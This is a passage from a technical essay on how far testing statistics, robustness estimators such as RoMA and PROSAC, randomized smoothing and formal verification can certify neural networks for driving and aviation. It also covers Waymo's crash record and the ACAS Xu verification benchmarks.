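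Independence is doubtful for a camera on a moving vehicle, because successive images are nearly identical. At ten images a second, one hour gives 36,000 images. If the network gets them all right and each counts as an independent trial, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1 in 12,000. But if each scene lasts ten seconds and the network gets either all of a scene's images right or all of them wrong, the hour contains only 360 trials, and the bound is 1 in 120. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a sudden change in driving conditions that leads a vehicle to make several mistakes in a row.

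An update changes the component, so strictly speaking n goes back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so carrying over the old record is harder to justify than after a one-line repair.

Distribution shift can greatly weaken the bound even when the component stays the same. Suppose a vehicle completes a million trials without a failure, 1% of them in fog. The overall failure rate is below 3 in a million, but the 10,000 foggy trials show only that the rate in fog is below 3 in 10,000. If the maker sells the vehicle in a place that is foggy half the time, the failure rate there could be 1.5 in 10,000, or 50 times the original bound.

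If an attacker chooses the inputs, they are no longer random draws. The attacker can cause an error at will, even one that would occur by chance only once in 10³¹ images. Failures are also no longer independent, because a pattern that fools one vehicle is likely to fool every other vehicle running the same network.

Simulation makes a large n easier to reach. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020. But a bound from simulation applies only to the simulated world. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that once tests are plentiful, the main doubt is whether we can trust the test equipment and the software that detects failures.

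### What prior confidence adds

An assessor normally knows more about a system than its test record shows. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before testing. But few people can justify a complete distribution, and when testing produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the distribution's details. Strigini, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues therefore developed conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the prior consistent with them that gives the lowest final confidence.

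Zhao and colleagues apply this to road deaths. The assessor has confidence θ that the car meets an engineering goal ε, which is much stricter than the required rate p. If no deaths occur, the worst prior puts all the favourable belief exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles, the probability that the car meets the requirement is then at least

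θe^(−nε) / (θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−np)).

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate and ε to a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. One who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million. The two methods require the same distance when θ, the assessor's starting confidence, is a little under one half.

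Most of the saving comes from the prior. The first assessor was already 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver, and the 69 million miles only raise the confidence from 90% to 95% that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If θ were 0.95, the formula would require no driving. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than ε. For the aviation target, with θ = 0.9 and a goal a hundred times stricter, the formula still gives about 750 million hours, or 86,000 years for one aircraft.

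A single death greatly increases the mileage required, to about 1.6 billion miles when θ = 0.9, according to the theorem of Zhao and colleagues. They assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since a tyre or an engine can always fail. After a death, the worst prior places the good car at that minimum rate, where a death would be extremely unlikely, so the death is strong evidence that the car is not the good one. This prior is harsh, and an assessor who could justify a more detailed one would need fewer miles.

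Salako and Zhao allow for doubt about whether the trials are independent, and find that testing can then be futile. If the assessor starts with too little confidence, even favourable results eventually reduce it, because a long run without failures may mean only that the trials resembled each other.

### Where the prior comes from

A developer's track record is weak evidence. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next will also succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 92% after ten successes. But hardly any developer has ten comparable systems whose tiny failure rates are known, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

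Zhao and colleagues would look instead at how many similar systems, verified in the same way, later turned out to be free of safety faults. They expect most of the confidence to come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can build these without machine learning and verify them conventionally. Rushby explains in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* why the learned part contributes so little. Engineers become confident that ordinary software has no faults by examining its requirements, design and code, but for a learned component they have only the training data to examine.

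The data for such priors are also poor. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody records how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) says that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents are very improbable are often wrong.

So people who want formal guarantees can fully accept conservative Bayesian inference, since a proof about the network is one way to raise θ. But a well-tested emergency brake may raise θ with less effort, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either.

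### Entering service in stages

The same theory offers a way to reach very low failure rates without testing for millennia first. If q is the probability that a system has no faults, and f is its failure probability per hour if it does have some, then the probability that it survives n hours is

q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ.

The first term does not shrink as n grows. According to Rushby, if q is above 0.9, the second term also stays well above zero as long as the hours already flown without failure are more than a tenth of the total in question. An aircraft type may fly 10⁹ hours in its whole life, so covering all of it at once would take 10⁸ hours of testing, and its maker can do only about 10⁵. But a new type enters service with only a few aircraft, and at first the authority needs confidence only about, say, the next six months, for which flight tests are enough. The first six months then support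 the next, with more aircraft in service, and the authority can ground the fleet if a fault appears. If each stage increases the total tenfold, four stages lead from 10⁵ hours to 10⁹.

This is a good argument for starting small, but it doesn't remove the risk for the first passengers, who fly when there is the least evidence. Littlewood and Strigini accept that an authority might set less strict requirements early in a system's life, and say this would rightly be a social and political decision about acceptable risk. The argument also requires a q of 0.9 at the start, and it would no longer hold if the system went through a major redesign along the way.

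### Waymo's record

Waymo's growth looks much like such a staged entry, except that the software kept changing. Its cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020, when public service opened there, and 20.9 million in 2024. By mid-2026 the whole fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026).

Through June 2026 the total was 271.3 million miles, and Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than its human benchmark. That is about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. With 3 observed crashes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the expected number is 7.8, so if the benchmark is right, the reduction is at least 87%. Crashes causing any injury and crashes in which an airbag deployed were both 82% lower.

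Constructing the benchmark is the difficult part. Waymo uses police-reported crashes and total mileage for the areas where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the count of crashes with any injury.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used federal crash reports from July 2021 to the end of 2024, but had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Companies had to report even trivial contact that no ordinary driver would mention, so the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles,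 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, it was slightly higher. Streetsblog's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

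A common criticism is that the average human driver is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a deployment "safe". They also note that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody in them, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that deployed airbags fell by about as much. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that the insurers' association NAMIC still wants credible data on claims, including their causes and repair costs.

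The size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate for crashes with any injury at 3.77 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.49. But even Waymo's own broad count of its injury crashes, 0.67 per million miles, is 55% below the lower human rate. The conclusion that these cars crash less often than people do on the same kinds of streets therefore looks solid, though the exact percentage looks uncertain.

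### Deaths, and the aviation target

The 3/n rule shows which comparisons this mileage can support. The table gives the distance a fleet would have to drive without an event to show that it does better than each rate. The last row assumes an average speed of 20 mph.

| Event | Rate to beat, per million miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash (Teoh and colleagues) | 4.06 | 0.7 million |
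| Crash with serious injury or worse (Waymo's benchmark) | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Involvement in a fatal crash (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.022 | 136 million |
| Road death, US average (RAND) | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Catastrophic failure at 10⁻⁹ per hour | 0.00005 | 60 billion |

The two rows on deaths differ because RAND counted deaths on all American roads, whereas Teoh and colleagues counted vehicles involved in fatal crashes in Waymo's areas, excluding freeways. The second rate is closer to how Waymo counts its own crashes. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 271 million miles would have been involved in about six fatal crashes. Waymo's improvement would be statistically significant only if its vehicles had been involved in no more than one. Waymo says that it has not yet driven enough to compare deaths separately, and includes them in the category of serious injury or worse. Teoh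 and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers would have averaged only 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of the same record.

The aviation target is far out of reach. At 20 mph, 271 million miles take about 14 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time show that the rate is below about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly 600 times the target. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need almost 290 years to drive 60 billion miles. Nobody requires a taxi to meet that target, and Waymo's count includes crashes that other drivers caused. But a runway detector whose failure would be catastrophic could not be certified on this kind of evidence.

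### Evidence that comes after the decision

Anyone deciding in 2020 whether to let the cars drive without a human had none of this evidence. The cars drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix that year. Even with no crashes, that distance could only have shown that the crash rate was below about 40 per million miles, which is ten times the human rate for police-reported crashes. Waymo had driven more than 20 million test miles by then, but mostly with a person ready to take over, and Zhao and colleagues argue that the trend in such takeovers is not a suitable basis for safety claims. Waymo says it uses a separate safety case to decide whether software is safe enough before releasing it, then checks those decisions against the crash record.

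Some of the earlier evidence came from simulations in which Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but it covers only the kinds of crashes that people have. A network that misreads a scene that any person would find easy may cause kinds of crashes that don't appear in police records.

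The record also combines many software releases. Waymo explains that splitting the record by release would reduce statistical power, and that researchers commonly pool versions when they study other safety technology. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service so far, but a claim about the next release also assumes that Waymo's development process will keep working. Between March and June 2026 the cars drove about 50 million miles. If one release had driven all of them without a serious crash, that would show a rate below 0.06 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.21. A fleet of this size can therefore check a release against human drivers within months, but only after that release is on the road.

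Safety is harder to establish in new places. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities without appreciable snow, and the company says its freeway mileage is still limited. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) lists a related story about a recall of almost 3,900 Waymo robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones.

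## Can stronger statistical methods certify a network?

The best evidence from the road arrives only after release. Several research groups have therefore developed statistical tests that an applicant can run on a finished network in the laboratory. In this work, "99% robust" can mean any of three things:

- If someone alters an image at random within a budget, the network keeps its answer 99% of the time.
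- If someone runs a particular attack on the images the network will meet, it succeeds on at most 1% of them.
- For 99% of images, no change within the budget alters the answer.

A network can do very well on one of these and badly on another. Sutton's networks, for example, withstood nearly all random changes but not directed attacks.

### Random changes: RoMA and gRoMA

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) models the certification of neural networks on that of jet engines. Engines sometimes fail, and no one requires proof that they can't. The manufacturer measures the mean time between failures, and a safety analysis then shows that the aircraft can tolerate engine failures. Treating a network the same way requires knowing the probability that it will fail.

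Counting very rare errors takes too many trials, as the 3/n bound shows. RoMA instead measures how close each trial came to an error and extrapolates to estimate the error rate. For a single image, it works as follows.

1. The software makes, for example, 1,000 copies of the image and changes every pixel value at random by up to ε.
2. It runs the network on each copy and records the highest confidence given to any wrong class.
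3. The Anderson–Darling test checks whether these scores fit a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
4. If they do not, the software replaces each score x with (xᵏ − 1)/k, choosing k to bring the scores as close to a normal distribution as possible. This is the Box–Cox transformation. If the scores fail the test again, RoMA returns no result for the image.
5. From the mean and standard deviation, the software calculates how likely a new copy is to receive a wrong answer with more than a set confidence, such as 60%.

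In one example, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The 60% threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the image's robustness score is about 96%. Wrong answers with less than 60% confidence don't count as failures, because Levy and Katz expect the system to warn its operator in such cases.

A second tool extends this from one image to a whole class. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, take 100 images of a class, run RoMA on those that the network classifies correctly, and average the scores. They use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error of this average. If every score must lie in a range of width w, the probability that the average of n scores is too high by t or more is at most

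exp(−2nt²/w²).

For a CIFAR-10 network with 93.7% test accuracy, the scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. The tolerance t was five percentage points, so the aeroplane result supports a failure rate below about 5%, not 0.09%. Even that depends on w. Scores can range from 0 to 1. With w = 1 and 100 images, the formula gives exp(−0.5), or 61%, which provides no assurance. Levy and colleagues report probabilities of at most 0.16% because they set w to ten standard deviations of the scores. But the inequality requires a range that contains every possible score, and a sample of scores can't establish one.

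### A published failure rate as the pass mark

Levy and Perl turn these tools into a procedure for regulators. The authority publicly sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of input changes that the network must withstand. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which allows some accidents in return for mobility. The developer then runs gRoMA, and the system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the published probability. Anyone can repeat the test, and the developer runs it again after an update.

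Their case study is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians with a camera. They adopt aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and divide it among sun glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs:

Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | condition i) ≤ 10⁻⁹.

For example, if glare affected 5% of driving time and received a third of the budget, the failure rate in glare could be up to 6.7 × 10⁻⁹. The case study is a plan for a test, and Levy and Perl leave a trial on a real deployed system to future work.

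The tools fall far short of this target. RoMA estimates a probability per image, while the target is a rate per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so if every error caused a failure, the limit per image would be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Levy and Perl also say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size in advance. For a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, it requires ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73,000 years at a million images a second. A run of 4.6 billion trials without a failure would support the same claim. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more because its bound does not tighten when the failure rate is close to zero.

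### Can anyone check the far tail?

The main evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compared it with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input space into ever smaller regions until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. On six small networks, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact answer. RoMA took about eight minutes per network, while Exact Count took between three and a half minutes and just over an hour. On a seventh small network and five networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, RoMA took less than 16 minutes. Exact Count did not finish on these networks in 24 hours, so nobody knows whether RoMA's estimates for them are right.

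The accuracy result means little for rare failures. In the six networks with known answers, between 10.6% and 95.4% of inputs violated the property. With rates that high, counting the failures among 10,000 random inputs would also usually give an estimate within one percentage point of the true rate. An error of one point is ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹. The two largest errors both made the network look safer than it was.

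In a normal distribution, one value in a billion lies more than six standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 1,000 scores is typically a little over three standard deviations above it, so the normality test can't check the distribution beyond that point. Suppose one random change in 100,000 makes the network confidently wrong. A sample of 1,000 will miss every such change 99% of the time. The sampled scores may then fit a bell curve, and RoMA could report a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ when the true rate is 10⁻⁵. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing a narrow but catastrophic weakness would lead to approval of an unsafe system.

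Many images also fail the normality test. Fewer than 13% of the CIFAR-10 test images passed it before the Box–Cox transformation, and RoMA returned a result for 82% of its queries in one experiment and 90% in another. When an image fails, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of input changes until it passes and flagging the changes left out. This discloses the gap, but the car will still encounter the glare that the developer excluded.

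Multi-level splitting can estimate the probability of rare failures without assuming a bell curve. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) adapts it to neural networks. The software finds, say, the score that 10% of random changes exceed, samples new changes only from above that score, finds the score that 10% of those exceed, and so on. Nine such steps reach a probability of one in a billion. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter chose not to use this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) because it seemed to lack formal guarantees. It could also miss an isolated pocket of failures, because the search follows rising scores and the scores may not rise near the pocket.

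Levy and Katz deliberately leave attackers out of RoMA. They assume that changes to an input arise by accident, from a scratched lens or a transmission fault, and Levy and Perl say that a pass does not cover malicious attacks. Valentin's argument supports this choice, and so does *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal et al., 2019), which defines robustness over the inputs a network actually receives. But the random changes then have to resemble real accidents. RoMA can sample from any distribution, but by default it draws changes uniformly, which is closer to sensor noise than to a scratch.

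### The success rate of known attacks

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a statistical test that accounts for an attacker. It defines a network's adversarial risk as the share of images that the network classifies correctly before an attack and wrongly after it. This risk depends on the attack's settings, such as the step size and number of steps in PGD. A network is called (α, ζ)-safe under an attack if the test concludes that the highest risk across all combinations of settings is at most α. The test must have a probability of at most ζ of reaching that conclusion when it is false.

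The test starts by assuming that the network is unsafe, meaning that at least one combination of settings has a risk above α. The software attacks a sample of images with each combination and calculates a p-value, an upper bound on the probability of so few successful attacks if the risk were above α. It declares the network safe only if the largest p-value is at most ζ. If a combination has a risk above α, its p-value is at most ζ with probability no greater than ζ. The largest p-value is at least as high, so the test declares an unsafe network safe with probability at most ζ.

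Feng and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images, α = 10% and ζ = 5%. By their formula, a network passes if the worst settings succeed on at most about 80 of the images. If an attack never succeeded, the p-value would be (1 − α)ⁿ, as for failure-free operation, so 1,000 images cannot support an α below about 0.3%. The test also doesn't limit the chance of failing a safe network.

The guarantee assumes that the images are independent draws from the distribution in use, that the attacker keeps to a fixed budget, and that the settings come from a finite list. Above all, it covers only the attack that the software ran. A network that merely masks its gradients could pass the PGD test and then fail against an attack designed for that network, as happened to many published defences. In these experiments, attacks that had access to the weights and used the network's gradients did more harm, with smaller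 budgets, than attacks that could only query it. Still, PROSAC improves on the usual robustness scores, which come without a margin of error.

### Every change within a radius: randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues use random sampling to obtain a guarantee against the worst case, which they do by changing the classifier. They start with any classifier f and build a new one, g. To classify an image, g makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer. If f gives the top class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, then g's answer stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

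R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The other classes together have a probability of at most 1 − p_A. Using this bound for p_B simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy images. An attacker who moves the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud around it by d. Most of the new cloud still overlaps the old one, which limits how much f's answers can change. The worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, which is the case Ford and colleagues used in their calculation. The share of copies in the top class then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, a change of length 1 lowers this share from 99% to 63%. g keeps its answer because the share doesn't fall to 50% until the length reaches 1.16. The proof holds for an f of any size or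 design.

Since nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, the software estimates it.

1. It runs f on 100 noisy copies to guess the top class.
2. It runs f on 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how often that class comes up.
3. It calculates a lower limit for p_A with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, it returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. A million samples would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ.

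*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that up to 0.1% of these certificates may be false, and that this is too many where security is critical. This objection is weaker than it looks, because lowering the false-certificate probability to one in a billion with the same 100,000 samples reduces the cap only from 3.8σ to about 3.5σ. False certificates also come from bad luck in the tester's own random numbers, which an attacker cannot choose.

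### How far smoothing has come, and what it costs

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a given size. The table gives ImageNet results from Cohen and colleagues and from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025).

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
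|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

Much of the improvement comes from cleaning each copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before it goes to f. Hedayatnia and colleagues also trained f on the cases that the diffusion model cleans worst. They tested only 100 images, so the 74% could be off by about nine points in either direction. Accuracy on unaltered images was 79% at best, compared with 91% for the best ordinary network.

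More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore sets the noise level separately for each image. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by a relative 9% to 17%, depending on the radius. It added about 60% to the computation for each answer on CIFAR-10.

These radii are small for a large image. A change of length 1 could take one pixel value from black to white, or alter 1,000 values by 8 brightness steps each. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, the same change is less than one brightness step per value. The usual ImageNet budget for attack tests, 4/255 for every value, allows changes of length 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. Stickers on a stop sign close to the camera would change the image by far more than any of these radii.

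The extra computation is needed in service as well as in testing, because a supplier who installs the original network f instead of g has no guarantee. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, but only 0.15 seconds to classify one from 100 noisy copies without a certificate. With so few copies, g abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also alter an image so that the vote is close and g abstains, which is a hazard if the aircraft needs an answer.

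According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), certification can still take 2,000 runs of the network per image. At that rate, a camera that takes ten images a second would require 20,000 runs a second. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that using a local linear approximation of the network makes certification nearly ten times faster.

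Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the computationally heavy check with a lighter one that they calibrate on sample images, which brings the total to 51 runs per image. At a radius of 0.14, their method approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing. But its guarantee holds only on average across future images, and it may approve up to 5% of them even though an attacker has changed the answer. The method reduces computation by giving up the guarantee for each individual image, which was the main attraction of smoothing.

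### What these methods do to the argument for proofs

The best argument for statistical methods is practical. RoMA and smoothing need only the network's outputs, so an independent laboratory can test a product whose maker will not reveal the weights. They also work on large networks, such as the ImageNet system of Hedayatnia and colleagues, which has more than 600 million weights, counting the diffusion model. RoMA and PROSAC produce a probability, which a safety analysis needs, and testers can rerun them after each update.

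Smoothing most fully addresses the concern that accurate networks fail on inputs close to ones they get right. For each image it certifies, it rules out such failures within the certified radius, apart from a small chance that the certificate is false. PROSAC measures how often known attacks find these failures, and RoMA measures how often random changes cause them. RoMA's measurement is the relevant one if nobody attacks the network, provided that the random changes are realistic.

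The statistics from all of these methods apply only to the distribution the sample came from. A smoothing certificate is the least limited, because it holds for any change within its radius, whatever the cause. But the 74% was measured on ImageNet photographs, and far fewer images from a runway camera in fog might be certifiable. An aircraft could compute a certificate for each image in flight and switch to a fallback when there is none. This would still miss some errors, because a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is right, and an image can be certified even when g confidently mistakes a taxiway for a runway.

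These methods also can't establish aviation's strictest failure rates. RoMA can estimate them only by extrapolating beyond its data, and PROSAC has the same limit as failure-free operation. Smoothing doesn't need to observe rare events, because it only requires one class to be clearly the most common prediction for the noisy copies, but it doesn't give a failure rate per hour.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius anyone can guarantee knowing only how often f gives each answer under the noise. For any change longer than R, some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer. Guaranteeing a larger radius for the same g requires knowing something else about f, such as its weights.

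## How is a property of a neural network proved, and for how large a network?

A tester who can only query a network has to infer its behavior on other inputs from samples, but someone who has the weights can reason about a whole set of inputs at once. A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, and a property that the output should have for every input in the set. A program called a verifier tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, an input in the set whose output violates it. For robustness around one photograph, the set contains every image within the budget ε of that photograph, and the property is that the correct class keeps the highest score.

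A very small network is enough to show how such proofs work. It takes one number x between −1 and 1 and computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

At least one of the two units is always zero, and y is the absolute value of x, so y is never more than 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove that y ≤ 1.5. Testing a million values of x would find no failure, but would leave the values between them untested.

### Ranges, lines and cases

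Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, pushes ranges through the network one layer at a time. If x lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum y lies between 0 and 2. The bound of 2 is true but too weak to prove y ≤ 1.5. It isn't a counterexample either, because y could equal 2 only if both units output 1 at once, and x would then have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The bound is weak because the method computes each unit's range separately, without tracking that both units depend on the same x.

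The problem grows with depth. For a unit in the first layer with weights w, the range extends ε‖w‖₁ to either side of the normal value, which is exactly how far an attacker could shift that one unit. From the second layer on, the calculation assumes that every earlier unit takes its worst-case value at once, although there may be no single image that produces that combination.

Splitting the input range at zero is enough to prove the property in the example. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1. For x between 0 and 1, the first outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0. In both cases y ≤ 1, and the two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

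Linear relaxation gets there without splitting. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, where l is negative and u positive. The graph of the ReLU is a line with one bend, and the smallest triangle around it has the sides

ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example, l is −1 and u is 1 for both units, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these gives y ≤ 1. The x terms cancel because each bound is a function of x rather than a constant.

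The triangle is not always this tight. Suppose the network instead computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. At x = 0 the triangle allows the first unit to be as high as 0.5 and the second as low as 0, so the best upper bound on the output is 0.5. To prove that the output stays below 0.1, a verifier has to split the input range at zero. ReLU is linear on each half, so the bound there is exactly 0.

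Modern verifiers combine the two ideas in a procedure called branch and bound.

1. The verifier computes linear bounds for the whole input set. If they prove the property, it stops.
2. Otherwise it searches for a counterexample, usually with an attack such as PGD.
3. If it finds none, it picks a unit and makes two smaller problems, one in which the unit's input is negative and one in which it is positive. It can also cut the input range in two.
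4. It repeats the procedure on each smaller problem until it has settled all of them, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

Intervals and triangles are sound, meaning that they never prove a false property as long as the arithmetic is exact. Used alone, they are not complete, because they sometimes give no answer. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because, after enough splits, only straight lines remain and the bounds become exact.

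The number of splits makes verification difficult. A ReLU is unstable if its input can be either negative or positive within the set. With k unstable units there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of cases, so each additional unit can double the work. Twenty units give about a million combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds let a verifier settle large groups of combinations together, so it rarely visits more than a tiny fraction of them, but this is not guaranteed.

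The number of unstable units depends on the size of the input set and on how the network is written. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called ReluSplitter that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. For instance, when x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is stable and equals x. The expression 0.5 + ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x) also equals x, but it contains two unstable units.

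### Logic puzzles as networks

Better bounds will not make every case easy. In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that could always quickly find one, or show that none exists, would also quickly solve many other problems for which no fast method is known.

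The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has variables that are true (1) or false (0) and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", which fails only when A and B are 0 and C is 1. The unit ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. One half of the network adds up a unit like this for each condition. The other half rules out fractions by computing A − ReLU(2A − 1) for each variable, which is zero when the variable is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Any input for which both halves output zero solves the puzzle, so a verifier that could quickly determine whether such an input exists could also quickly determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

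This result concerns the hardest networks, and many real ones are much easier. The yearly competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes 100 puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables each, and four of the thirteen verifiers solved them all. The result still means that nobody can promise in advance how long a proof will take. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Lipschitz Thinking* that it rules out complete verification in real time for any network of interesting size.

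### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system with 45 neural networks. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Its input is five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. It scores each of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

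The ten properties were stated in terms a pilot would recognise. One requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex checks such properties by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It first allows violations of the ReLU rule, then repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing.

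According to Ladner and colleagues, the original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Researchers now use 186 combinations of network and property as a standard test: four properties on all 45 networks, and six on one network each. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each, often in a few seconds. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample is also useful, because it is an exact situation in which the network gives the wrong advice.

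ACAS Xu is close to ideal for proofs because each of its five inputs has a physical meaning, so an engineer can state what the network should do across a whole region of inputs. A network that takes camera images has thousands of inputs, and whether anyone can write comparable properties for it is a separate problem.

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Engineers can also train a network to be easy to verify. Provable training uses an upper bound on the worst loss, instead of the loss that PGD finds, which can be too low. Interval propagation gives every class a range of possible scores, and the software computes the loss as if the correct class had its lowest score and every other class its highest. If this loss is small enough, the intervals are enough to prove that the network is robust.

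Interval bounds are so pessimistic that a network can satisfy them only by becoming much simpler, which costs accuracy. A method called MTL-IBP therefore mixes the two losses:

L = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_bound.

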